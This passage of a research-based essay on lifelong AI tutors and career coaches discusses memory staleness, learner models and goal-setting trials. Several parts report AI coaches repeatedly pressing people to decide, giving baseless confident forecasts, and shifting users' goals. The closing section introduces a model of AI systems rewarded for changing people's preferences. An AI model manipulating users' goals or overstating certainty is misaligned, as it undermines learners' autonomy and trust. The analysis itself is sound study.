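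Suppose she then says she would be willing to move. The coach can overwrite the old note, mark it as out of date, or add a new note and leave the old one unchanged. Some systems also lower the rank of unused notes over time. This clears away trivia but doesn't correct anything, and a closely matching question can still bring back a low-ranked note. A note that is still true can also sink so far down the ranking that the coach never retrieves it again.

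Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, argue that a stored item needs much more than its text. Applied to Marit's note, the fields they list might look like this:

| Field | Marit's note |
|---|---|
| Content | Wants jobs near her parents |
| Permission | Marit agreed to its use in career advice |
| Scope | Job searches only; employers may not see it |
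| Changeability | Marit can revise it; the coach asks again after a year |
| Source | Her own words; she gave her father's illness as the reason |
| Decisions affected | Two job lists |
| Kind of item | A preference, not a fixed rule |
| Time | March, age 19 |

Most memory systems, they report, explicitly represent only the first of these fields.

### Who may change the learner model

AI tutors differ in how freely the language model can revise the learner model, the system's record of the learner. In TutorLLM and TASA, knowledge tracing estimates what the learner knows from their answers, and the language model works from those estimates. DeepTutor and AgentTutor let the agent rewrite the learner model based on its interactions with the learner.

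Knowledge tracing keeps conversation from affecting the estimates, so Marit can't raise her score in fractions just by talking. Developers can also check the predictions against her next answers. But the method only works for skills that have exercises. An agent that writes its own profile can record that she explains faults clearly to colleagues, or that she is thinking of leaving the trade. It can also misread a joke, and its profile has no equivalent of the slip and guess probabilities that keep knowledge tracing from giving one answer too much weight.

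A lifelong coach would need both methods. It could sensibly base its skill estimates on answers and treat remarks as notes or, at most, as weak evidence of skill. If Marit said that fractions were easy now, the coach would give her a fraction problem to solve.

Whatever method it uses, a coach must be able to check what it writes and recover from mistakes, and researchers have neglected both. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by which stages of a record's life they address. Retrieval appears in 269 and writing in 200, but only 87 deal with checking a record before the agent relies on it, and 66 with forgetting. Just 27 offer any form of rollback, which means undoing the decisions that a bad record caused. None reports how often recovery succeeds after records become corrupted, or what resources it requires. These figures depend on what the survey searched for and how it sorted the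 results, but most of its search rounds looked for work on the neglected stages, so the shortage is probably real. Interest is growing, with the share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rising from 12 per cent in 2023 to 46 per cent in 2026.

In Marit's case, the coach could easily correct the note about local jobs, but it would also have to find every job list it had filtered using that note and tell her which employers it had left out. It could do so only if it had logged which notes it used for each list. Some of the vacancies would be gone by the time she heard about them.

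### When facts change without an announcement

People rarely tell an assistant that something they said last year no longer holds. They mention a new flat or a baby and expect it to work out what else has changed.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether language models can do this. They built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In others the model has to work out a consequence, as when someone who cycles to work breaks a leg. The researchers buried the two remarks in long conversation histories and asked three kinds of question. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2 per cent overall:

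| Question | Same fact changed | Change had to be inferred from another fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Makes a request that depends on the current fact | 71% | 55% |

The middle row matters most for a coach, because people's questions often contain old beliefs about themselves. If Marit asks at 41 which courses to avoid because she is bad at ratios, a coach that accepts the premise will reinforce that belief, even though its records contain two decades of evidence against it.

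Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, the best existing memory system in their test, had more trouble recognising when old notes needed updating than finding new information. For the first two kinds of question, it retrieved the newer evidence in 77.5 per cent of cases. But when new evidence came in and the system had the matching old note in view, it classified the note as needing an update only 3.3 per cent of the time.

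Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that compares each new statement with existing notes as it arrives, and decides whether to keep, retire or replace each note, or mark it as unresolved. This raised the overall score of a small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, mostly because the prototype recognised and rejected outdated facts. It scored 32 and 43 per cent when a request depended on the current fact without stating it, well below Gemini. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a later repair method that raised accuracy under a strict version of the test from 68.6 to 73.6 per cent. The improvement was mainly on requests of that kind, and there was none on a harder set of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, and newer models may do better. All of these tests used invented users.

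The problem also seems to grow with time. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated conversations with ten users over a week, a month and a quarter. Their scoring takes marks off for using obsolete information:

score = share of current facts included − λ × share of obsolete facts used

λ is the proportion of the marking criteria that concern obsolete facts. The score can't fall below zero. Suppose a good answer should include three current facts and avoid one obsolete fact, so λ is 0.25. An answer that includes all four gets 1 − 0.25 × 1, or 0.75, but would get full marks on a test that checked only for the current facts.

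Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems and found that the average penalty rose from 18.2 points over a week to 29.5 over a quarter, out of a possible 300. The systems also recalled fewer current facts over the quarter, so the penalty grew from about 12 per cent to about 29 per cent of the marks they would otherwise have earned. The researchers then examined 25 bad recommendations and traced 16 to outdated notes. In one case, the system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. All six systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the simulated users averaged nearly 2,000 sessions in a quarter, far more than any learner would have. The trend is a reason for concern about records kept for decades, but nobody has measured a record that long.

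Part of the trouble is searching by similarity. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) asked for the current version of public facts that change, such as which team an athlete plays for. The old and new versions match the question about equally well, and the search put an outdated one first 53 per cent of the time. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first in 92.5 per cent of cases. But the outdated version usually stayed in the results, and one of the two language models answering from them did worse than with the unsorted results.

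Overwriting the old version avoids this if the software can identify when two statements concern the same fact. With one common method, which treats sufficiently similar statements as the same fact, the current version came first 86 per cent of the time when every statement used the person's full name, but 51 per cent of the time when later statements used short forms of the name. Marit's remarks would be vaguer still, since she might call the same job "the plant", "my old place" and "that nightmare".

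Sometimes both notes are still true. Marit may want more money and also want to keep her afternoons free. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models on 541 such cases and gave them all the relevant notes. The models noticed the conflict more reliably than they acted on it, and often described it without asking the question that would have changed their recommendation. A coach that talks to someone every week has many chances to ask about such conflicts.

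### Why labels last longer than mistakes about skills

A coach tends to correct a wrong estimate of a skill, because it can soon check the estimate against the person's work. If the coach overrates Marit's skill with fractions, she gets the next few sums wrong and the coach lowers its estimate.

The coach has no such test for her interests, traits and ambitions. It infers them from her remarks and choices, then uses those inferences to decide what to show her. If it infers that she isn't interested in management, it will stop suggesting management courses. She will then open none, which will seem to confirm the inference.

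The AgeMem case study shows how such a label gets into the record. A user says they are a visual learner and like 60-minute study sessions, and the agent stores both claims in one note under "learning style". Later the user asks for 120-minute sessions, and the agent updates the note. When the user confirms the new length, the agent deletes the note and writes a new one that omits the old preference. "Visual learner" stays in the record through both changes, and nobody questions it. When the user asks for a study plan, the agent fills the first morning with diagrams and videos and leaves out coding, although the user already knows some Python.

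Yu and colleagues present this as a success, and the agent did remember and use what the user said. But the note "User is a visual learner" records a remark as a fact, and the tidying-up also removed the evidence that this user's stated preferences can change. AgeMem learned to manage memory on questions about Wikipedia articles, with the relevant facts marked in advance. That training would not have taught it to treat what people say about themselves as uncertain.

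People have preferences about how they study, but there are good reasons to doubt that they learn more when teaching matches those preferences. In 2008 a team led by the psychologist Harold Pashler said that a convincing test would need to show visual learners doing better with visual teaching and verbal learners doing better with verbal teaching. If everyone does better with diagrams, there is no reason to sort people into types. The team found almost no sound studies that showed this pattern. In 2024 Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found a modest average benefit from matching, with an effect size of 0.31. But only about a quarter of the outcomes showed the pattern Pashler's team had asked for, and the two researchers concluded that the benefits were too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use of matching.

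A coach could nonetheless become more and more certain of the label. Suppose Marit calls herself a visual learner at 19, and the coach starts with a 50 per cent probability that she is right. It assumes that a visual learner succeeds in 80 per cent of lessons built on diagrams and that anyone else succeeds in 60 per cent. Suppose too that the label means nothing, and that everyone succeeds in 80 per cent of these lessons. After ten lessons, eight of them successful, the odds in favour of the label are:

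(0.8 / 0.6)^8 × (0.2 / 0.4)^2 ≈ 2.5

That puts the probability at 71 per cent. After 50 lessons with the same success rate, it reaches 99 per cent. The calculation is correct, but the assumed 60 per cent is wrong, and the coach won't discover this from Marit's lessons because she gets diagrams every time.

To find out, the coach would have to vary the format at random, sometimes teaching a comparable topic through text or hands-on work, and test her days later without help. It would probably learn more about the topics than about Marit, since a wiring diagram helps almost anybody with wiring. It could also avoid much of the harm by writing a more careful note, such as "At 19, said she likes diagrams", with a date for asking again.

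### A model that belongs to the learner

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, proposed a lifelong learner model as an alternative to the Primer. The model would exist independently of any application, and applications would add to it and consult it only with the learner's permission.

Personis, a system that Kay and her colleagues built, stores evidence separately from conclusions. Applications add dated pieces of evidence, each with its source, and the system works out an answer only when an application requests one. Two applications can interpret the same evidence by different rules. Marit's maths teacher might ask whether she can add fractions and get an answer based on this month's exercises. When Marit is 41, a training provider could ask the same question, and a stricter rule would ignore evidence more than five years old. If a rule turns out to be bad, developers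 can replace it and recalculate from the stored evidence, which would be impossible with an agent that keeps only its latest summary.

In 2019 Kay and Bob Kummerfeld developed these ideas into the Personal User Model for Life-long, Life-wide Learners. It would combine data from the many devices and applications a person uses and leave the person in control of that data.

The practical obstacle is getting institutions to agree on what their records mean. Marit's school records "ratios", her college records "circuit calculations", and her employer records that she passed a safety course. Somebody has to define how these relate and update the definitions as syllabuses change. Companies also have little commercial reason to hand over a record that keeps customers with them.

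### Looking inside, arguing and editing

Open learner models differ in how much control they give the learner. An inspectable model lets Marit see that the coach puts her mastery of ratios at 40 per cent, and perhaps why. A negotiable model lets her dispute the figure, and she and the coach then have to settle it through evidence or discussion. An editable model lets her change the figure herself.

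Evidence that letting learners see their records improves learning is encouraging but mixed. In 2017, Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven reported two classroom experiments with 302 American pupils, aged roughly 12 to 14, using a program that teaches equations. Some pupils could see the program's estimates of their skills and received prompts to assess themselves. In the first, smaller experiment, these pupils learned more. In the larger one, seeing the estimates made no difference overall, but it helped pupils who also had a say in which problems came next. An estimate may be of little use to someone who can't act on it. Both experiments were short and covered one topic, so they can't show the effects of seeing one's own record for 20 years.

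Editing could make the model less accurate, because pupils may overrate themselves or raise a score to skip boring exercises. When Marit makes a claim about a skill, the coach can reduce this problem by treating it as one more piece of evidence. Suppose the coach's estimate is 0.40 and she says she has mastered the skill. If 70 per cent of pupils who have mastered it would say so, and 40 per cent of those who haven't, the estimate rises to 0.54. The coach then sets a problem. Using the slip and guess probabilities from the previous section, a wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.13, compared with 0.08 if she had made no claim, so one question removes most of the effect of a false claim.

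The objection is much weaker for ambitions. If Marit says she no longer wants to be an engineer, she is the best authority on that, and a coach that keeps the old goal on statistical grounds has made the record worse. Traits fall in between. She may be wrong about how she learns best, but the coach has no correct answer to check against either, so it should keep her account and its own observations separate and show her both.

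Employers and examiners need results that the learner cannot change, so those results belong in a separate certified record. If everything is kept in one record, the need for trustworthy certificates becomes a reason to deny her any control over unrelated notes.

An open record is also less useful if the learner can see only part of it. ChatGPT's memory summary, for instance, can be incomplete. If Marit can correct the summary but not the notes behind it, an error she has fixed can come back.

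### Moving and deleting the record

Suppose a better coach comes out when Marit is 30. Her current one has 18 years of notes, while the new one would have none and would ask her things she has explained many times. She might reasonably stay with the worse coach, and the longer she stays, the more she would lose by leaving. This lock-in weakens the pressure on a provider to improve.

One proposed remedy is the Human Context Protocol, which a Stanford workshop report discussed in March 2026. A person would keep their preferences and context in a store they control and give each AI service access to the parts it needs. The proposal resembles Kay's idea, applied to AI assistants in general.

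How much of the record can move to another coach depends on how it is stored. Notes in plain language move easily, but a mastery estimate of 0.95 on "skill 417" is useless without a definition of the skill. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that some systems keep memory as a model's internal states, which another model can't normally use. Others train what they learn into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, where individual records are hard to find or remove. A provider could also dispute ownership, accepting that Marit's goals belong to her but claiming that what its agent learned about teaching her is a trade secret.

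Transferring her record to a new coach also transfers any mistakes in it. If the new coach receives the label "visual learner" without its source or date, it has even less basis for questioning the label than the old coach had. An export should therefore include the evidence behind each conclusion, although this exposes more of her private life to each service that receives it.

Ding and colleagues describe a memory interface that lets users see and delete stored items, but deleting an item does not remove the summaries and embeddings derived from it. If Marit deletes the note about wanting to live near her parents, the summary that calls her "home-oriented" remains. To delete the note properly, the coach would have to record which notes went into each summary and rebuild the affected summary without the deleted note.

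That requirement conflicts with the need to honour requests to forget. Ding and colleagues note that a permanent log of every change makes a system easier to audit but makes such requests harder to carry out. A coach could record that it removed a note on a certain date without keeping the content. It would then be unable to explain advice that depended on that note, but Marit might accept this in order to have the note deleted. The section on testing, design rules and law discusses what she is legally entitled to.

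### When only one side remembers

Even an accurate record can give its holder power. If Marit talks to her coach three times a week from age 12 to 41, they will have more than 4,500 conversations. She will have forgotten most of them, but the coach can search them all in seconds.

Some writers call this memory power asymmetry. When Marit considers becoming a supervisor, the coach can remind her that at 26 she said she hated being in charge of people. The quotation may be exact, but she can't remember that she said it after one terrible week, or that she said the opposite a month later. Whoever controls the coach decides which remark comes up. People also rely on others forgetting. A friend's memory of Marit's failures at 15 fades, which makes it easier for her to change.

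But the record could also strengthen her position. She could use it to show an employer what she has done, or to check her memory of why she left a job. People already accept medical files that they couldn't reproduce from memory. But a medical file covers a limited subject, and doctors don't use it to advise patients on what to do with their lives.

Giving Marit the same search tool as the coach would reduce the imbalance, as would showing the surrounding conversation whenever the coach quotes her. Neither would help much if she never looked. Expiry dates require no effort from her. The coach could delete remarks about her character after a year or two unless she chose to keep them, and retain her exercise results for longer. The coach would lose some useful context, and at 41 she would occasionally have to repeat herself.

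## Setting and revising academic and career goals

Knowing that Marit enjoys training apprentices and won't work nights isn't enough for a coach to advise her when her plant closes. The coach also has to help her use these facts to choose between particular courses and jobs, and later to judge whether her choice still suits her. Young people already take career questions straight to general AI tools such as ChatGPT, according to FE News' *Why We Need Better Evidence to Inform the Development and Use*, an article about a review by the Nuffield Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, two British research organisations.

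### From interests to a first step

The coach and learner repeat a cycle of identifying interests and constraints, drafting options, choosing one, acting on it and reviewing the result. With Marit at 41, the coach might start by asking which parts of her job she would miss. She mentions the apprentices, then says that she can't move house until her daughter finishes school in two years. The coach drafts some options, including the same work at a plant an hour away and a teaching qualification, and lists what each would cost and what would have to be true for it to work. She leans towards teaching. They agree on a step she can take soon, sitting in on two days of classes at the technical college before the end of March. Afterwards they review what she learned and use it to start the cycle again.

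The opening questions matter because people leave out constraints that seem obvious to them. *Same Stories, Different Journeys* (2026) describes JobMate, which turns career posts on the social network RedNote into characters that students can question. In a study of 24 university students that compared JobMate with ordinary browsing, the conversations led students to state limits and criteria they had not put into words before. Students could also dispute JobMate's assessment of their abilities, as Marit could with a negotiable learner model. The section on biased advice discusses assessments that wrongly rule options out.

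Students seem willing to negotiate their goals with a coach. Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, analysed 4,352 messages between 38 students and a goal coach over one week. Thirty students reshaped or rejected at least one suggestion, and 30 accepted at least one unchanged. One student objected that finishing assignments by 9 p.m. put them under pressure. But it is easier to move a deadline than to tell a coach you have had for 20 years that you no longer want the career it has been helping you build.

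### When to reopen a goal

In many goal-setting tools, users enter a goal once and the tool then tracks their progress. *GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes a coach that lets students scale down, pause or extend their goals. The software can also add two check-ins to a student's calendar, one halfway through the planned period and one at its end. Thirty undergraduates completed a one-week trial, which was long enough for them to adjust a study plan but too short for their long-term ambitions to change.

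A yearly review is a sensible minimum for a career goal, but some events should prompt one sooner, such as a plant closing, a licensing rule changing, or a parent falling ill. Marit can also have reason for an early review if she follows the whole plan and makes no progress, keeps putting it off, or simply wants something else. She and the coach can agree on some triggers beforehand, while she is calm. A rule such as "If I haven't passed the second module by June, we look at other courses" protects her from giving up after one bad mark and from carrying on for years out of habit.

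A coach can help by asking whether the problem is the goal or the plan for reaching it. If Marit fails an exam at 19 and says she is leaving electronics, the coach can ask whether she would still want to leave if she had passed. If she says no, she probably needs to study differently.

If she says yes, the coach still has to work out whether she will think so next month. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in five trainees who say this after a failure has lastingly changed their mind, and that 90 per cent of those would say it again a month later, compared with 30 per cent of the others. If Marit repeats it after a month, the probability of a lasting change rises from 20 to 43 per cent, and if she says it again a month after that, it rises to 69 per cent. If she says at the first check that she is glad she stayed, it drops to 3 per cent. Repeated answers are weaker evidence than this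 when one bad supervisor explains them all, so the coach should ask under different conditions, such as after a holiday or a good week at work.

A coach could also err by waiting too long to support a change. In 2021 the economist Steven Levitt reported an experiment in which thousands of people struggling with a decision used a virtual coin toss as advice. On important matters such as quitting a job, people whose toss favored a change were more likely to make one, and six months later they reported being happier than those whose toss favored staying put. The participants had volunteered on a website and were already torn, so the result applies at most to close decisions. Still, it is evidence against treating every wish to leave as a passing mood.

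### The Leon trial

The most careful test of an AI career coach so far covers two weeks. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States, with an average age of 35, to three groups. They asked everyone to set three career-related goals for the coming month. One group typed in their goals. Another first answered written questions about their background, what energised them, their priorities and their constraints. The last group discussed similar topics for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model.

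Two weeks later, participants rated their own progress on a seven-point scale. Those who had talked to Leon reported more progress than those with no support (d = 0.33), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. They reported only slightly more progress than the questionnaire group (d = 0.08), a difference that chance could easily produce. Given the standard error that Schimpf and colleagues report, Leon could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 standard deviations worse than the questionnaire to 0.35 better.

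| | No support | Questionnaire | Leon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 105 | 111 | 107 |
| Progress after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| How far the goals were their own (−8 to +8) | 1.76 | 1.92 | 2.04 |
| How specific the goals were (0 to 4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| Goals unrelated to career | 13.2% | 10.6% | 40.3% |

The analysis covers 323 people. It excludes 89 who dropped out or failed an attention check in the first session and another 105 who did so at the follow-up. Losses at the follow-up were similar in all three arms, but 53 of the 89 people lost in the first session came from the questionnaire arm, where the software made people spend at least 20 minutes. Those who finished may have been unusually persistent, which would make the questionnaire look more effective than it was.

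The coach's clearest effect was to make people feel accountable for their goals. Right after the session, Leon's group scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on this than the questionnaire group and 0.68 higher than the group with no support. Two weeks later, the lead over the questionnaire group had shrunk to 0.09. Schimpf and colleagues argue that felt accountability is what a conversation adds to written reflection, and in their statistical model it accounts for a small advantage in progress. But they did not randomly assign this feeling, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and get more done.

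Leon did not make people's goals more their own. The trial measured this by adding up how much people pursued a goal because they enjoyed and valued it, then subtracting how much they pursued it out of guilt or outside pressure. Scores could range from −8 to +8, and all three groups averaged close to 2. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that a coach has little room to raise the score when people choose their own goals.

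The last row of the table may matter most for a long-term coach. Participants were asked for career-related goals, yet four in ten goals in Leon's arm were about something else, most often fitness and health. Because participants were assigned to Leon at random, the conversation must have changed what they wrote down. This comes close to goal influence, although a written goal isn't the same as a want. Schimpf and colleagues think the coach may have uncovered what people really cared about, since it was instructed to follow their priorities. Within Leon's arm, people with at least one such goal rated their goals as more their own. But a question about what energises you could also just bring the gym to mind, and the arm as a whole scored no higher than the others on this measure. The shift also makes the progress scores harder to compare, because going to the gym three times a week is a different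 kind of task from finding a new job.

The goals people set with Leon were also more specific, with clearer dates and targets. According to Schimpf and colleagues, *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with five versions of a goal-setting chatbot, had already pointed to better-formed goals. In the Leon trial, a Claude model scored the goals without information about which arm they came from, but it might still give higher scores to the kind of wording that another Claude model helps people write.

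Well-formed goals may not lead to better results. In 2019 Christopher Dobronyi, Philip Oreopoulos and Uros Petronijevic reported on about 1,400 first-year students at a Canadian university, some of whom completed an online goal-setting exercise. The exercise had no detectable effect on grades, credits or whether students returned for a second year. The Leon trial, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measured progress only through participants' own reports.

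### Pressing for a decision

Another trial found that talking to an AI can leave people less settled than filling in a survey. Serena Soh and colleagues ran a four-day career programme in which young adults chose a goal, picked an obstacle to tackle, planned three steps and imagined their future. Some did this by talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others answered nearly the same questions in a survey. In the larger of two studies, which 224 people completed, those who talked to the AI were slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful afterwards. They also scored higher on career flexibility, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers. Although this wider exploration might suit a 20-year-old, the programme was meant to help people commit.

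*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 17,930 messages from the two studies to find out why. In the larger study, the AI asked each participant about ten times to make a decision. Fifteen per cent of the replies contained no decision, and the AI then almost always asked again. Just over half of the people it pressed gave in, and the commitments they then made were the least certain in the whole collection. The survey, by contrast, had asked each question once and accepted any answer.

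Participants who received one standard deviation more of these demands reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt at the end. The link held after Nepal and colleagues adjusted for people's initial doubt. This correlation doesn't show that the demands caused the doubt, because hesitant people draw more demands and may be heading for doubt anyway. The smaller study showed a weaker link that could be due to chance, and nothing in the conversations predicted how people felt a month later.

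Even so, the participants sounded more certain at the end of a session than at the beginning, so their closing messages would have been a misleading measure of the coach's effect.

The AI also did little to test people's plans. In the larger study it was instructed to ask gently challenging questions, but it raised a doubt of its own in only 1.2 per cent of its messages, and more than half of the participants never received one. Nepal and colleagues propose adding a second model whose only job is to raise one counterpoint per session. They also recommend that a coach limit how often it asks for a decision and accept it when someone declines. The same restraint should apply to the monthly question about whether Marit still wants to leave electronics, since asking too often could add to the doubt it is meant to measure.

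### Letters from a future self

Some designers try to make distant goals vivid. In *Letters from Future Self*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 36 South Koreans aged 20 to 27 to write a letter to themselves three years ahead. Twelve then wrote the reply themselves, twelve received a reply that an AI wrote in the voice of their future self, and twelve chatted with such an AI. Average scores for career identity, on a seven-point scale, rose from 4.30 to 5.13 right after the exercise and were 4.85 a week later. The three groups did not differ significantly, but with twelve people in each, only a large difference would have shown up. No group went without the exercise, so some of the rise may come from taking part in a study.

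The interviews raise a concern that the scores do not measure. Some participants treated the AI as a fortune teller and believed its suggestions were certain to come true. One asked how many years it would take to pass an exam, and the AI said within two, though it had no basis for such a precise forecast. Another, who had received a letter, resolved to pass an exam that year to reach the life the letter described.

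Jeon and colleagues recommend offering several future selves, each living out a different possibility. For Marit, one might teach and miss the money, while another stays in maintenance and gets called out at night. These futures should include drawbacks, because the letters in the study were hopeful, and a single happy future promotes whichever plan the person already had. When she asks about her chances of passing an exam, the coach should tell her what share of similar candidates pass.

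### Exploring and committing

At some point Marit has to stop comparing options and pursue one. How long she should keep exploring depends partly on how many years she has left to use what she learns.

Suppose a year in a field she knows is worth 6 to her, counting pay, interest and everything else she cares about. She could spend one year trying another field. There is a 10 per cent chance that the new field is worth 10 a year and a 90 per cent chance that it is worth only 3, in which case she goes back. The trial year is worth 0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 3, or 3.7 on average, which is 2.3 less than staying. In each later year she has a 10 per cent chance of being 4 better off, which is worth 0.4 on average.

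| Working years left, including the trial | Cost of the trial | Expected later gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.3 | 15.6 | +13.3 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 9.6 | +7.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0 | −2.3 |

The trial is worthwhile when seven or more years remain, so it makes sense for Marit at 41 as well as at 19. A coach that looks only one year ahead considers only the bottom row and never suggests the trial. A coach that counts every later year will not suggest it either if the coach discounts the future steeply. At a discount rate of 18 per cent a year, the later gains never add up to 2.3, however long the career.

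The trial is worthwhile if the chance of finding the better field exceeds about 2 per cent for someone with 40 years left, or 13 per cent for someone with five. A young person's coach can therefore be quite wrong about this chance and still give good advice.

The assumption that she can go back unharmed matters much more. If a year away permanently lowered the value of her old field from 6 to 5.5, she would lose 0.5 a year in the nine cases out of ten where the new field disappoints. That average loss of 0.45 a year exceeds the expected gain of 0.4, so the trial would never be worthwhile. How much she gives up to find out matters too. A one-month placement that revealed just as much would set her back about 0.2, which the expected gain would make up within half a year. A coach should look for placements, evening classes and people she could shadow before it recommends a bigger change.

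These are averages, but Marit has only one career. Nine times out of ten, she will have a worse year and learn only that she was right to stay. Someone with savings can cope with that more easily than someone with a mortgage, so the coach has to ask which situation she is in.

### Why careers teach a coach so slowly

The 10 per cent in that example would presumably have to come from what happened to other people who switched. Feedback of this kind takes years to arrive, whereas Khan Academy's test of a change to Khanmigo took 12 days. Suppose that one style of advice leaves 60 per cent of people content with their work after ten years and another leaves 55 per cent. To detect the difference reliably, a developer would need to assign about 1,500 people to each style at random and wait ten years.

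The coach also can't try both styles on Marit and compare the results. Knowledge tracing can learn from hundreds of her answers, but if she becomes a teacher, nobody will observe the career she would have had in maintenance. She also differs from people who chose otherwise, so their results are only a limited guide to hers. Researchers can partly address this problem by randomising the advice. AEA RCT Registry's *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* describes a trial with about 4,000 jobseekers that compares guidance from AI, from people and from both. It also varies whether the AI only makes a recommendation or goes on to persuade the person and help them act, which could show how much of the effect comes from information and how much from persuasion and help.

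The labour market may change before a long trial produces results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll data on millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed work. It finds no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. A coach that learned in 2021 which first jobs lead to good careers would be relying on evidence from a market that young people no longer face.

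Economists disagree about the cause. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, use data on 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in four countries. They argue that it is too early to blame AI, because the occupations most exposed to it are largely the ones that moved to working from home. The timing gives them some support, since the junior share of hiring in those countries was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out (*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*). Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes a paper by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. However, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers in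 the United States and Britain have also found weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If AI is doing the work that juniors used to do, a 22-year-old programmer may need to consider another field. If juniors aren't getting trained because they work remotely, she may only need a job where she sits next to experienced colleagues. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* calls for much more detailed data on which workplaces use AI, so that researchers can distinguish between the two explanations. Until they do, a coach should tell her that the cause is in dispute and look for steps that make sense either way, such as taking a job with close supervision.

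### Evidence that covers years

No study has followed people with an AI career coach for years, so the nearest evidence comes from human coaches. Schimpf and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials of coaching that found an average effect of 0.59 across performance, well-being and reaching goals. That is well above Leon's 0.33, but the two figures come from different people and measures.

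In 2014 Eric Bettinger and Rachel Baker reported on 13,555 American college students, mostly non-traditional ones such as working adults. Lotteries decided which students got a coach. The coaches contacted their students regularly for up to a year to discuss their goals and how their daily work served those goals. After one year, coached students were about five percentage points more likely to still be enrolled. The difference was still three to four points after two years, so coaching can have effects that last well after it ends. But the study counted staying enrolled as success, even for a student who would have done better to leave. An AI coach trained on the same measure would learn to talk people out of quitting. The next section discusses these incentives.

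Personal contact may be hard to replace. In 2018 Oreopoulos and Petronijevic reported an experiment with more than 4,000 students at a Canadian university. Regular meetings with an older student who acted as a coach raised average grades in a small group by about 0.3 standard deviations, while a one-off online exercise and a programme of text messages had no effect. An AI coach is somewhere between the text messages and the older student, and trials so far don't show which it is closer to.

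Studies of early and late specialisation offer some evidence about how long to explore before committing. Ofer Malamud compared England, where students choose a subject before university, with Scotland, where they typically choose about two years in. English graduates were more likely to end up in occupations unrelated to their degree, which suggests that the extra time helped Scottish students find a subject that suited them. Among people who graduated in 1980, those who switched to unrelated work earned less at first, but their pay grew faster and the difference disappeared after several years. The two countries differ in other ways, and choosing a university subject is not the same as choosing a career. Still, the pay pattern is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a switch that seems like a mistake after one year can prove reasonable over a longer period.

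Early results can also make a choice look better than it is. In 2017 Eric Hanushek and three colleagues used data from 11 countries to compare people who had trained for a particular occupation with people who had a general education. Those with vocational training were more likely to have a job when young but less likely to have one later in life, especially in countries with large apprenticeship systems. The study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, so differences between generations may account for part of the pattern. If the pattern holds, a coach that judged its advice by whether Marit had a job at 22 would count her electronics training as a success and learn of any drawback only when her plant closed 19 years later.

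## Why a coach can be rewarded for changing a learner's goals

The calculations about exploring and committing assumed that each field had a fixed value to Marit. A coach that talks to her for decades could change those values. It could then raise its score either by helping her get what she wants or by leading her to want something it can supply more easily. Whether the second approach raises the score depends on whether the coach's objective counts Marit's judgement before, during or after the change.

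Most methods for training AI systems assume that people's preferences stay the same, so they don't address this question. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and worked out the consequences.

### A model in which values can change

The standard mathematical model of a system that learns from rewards is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a single, unchanging reward function that assigns a number to each step. The system learns a policy, or way of choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward.

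Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set of possible states of mind. Each one, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person judges what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each also has its own reward function, R_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability of moving to situation s′ and state of mind θ′, given the current situation s, the current state of mind θ and the action a

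For a coach, s might be the courses Marit has passed, θ might be what she cares about, and a might be the suggestion the coach makes today. The suggestion can change both her circumstances and how she will judge them.

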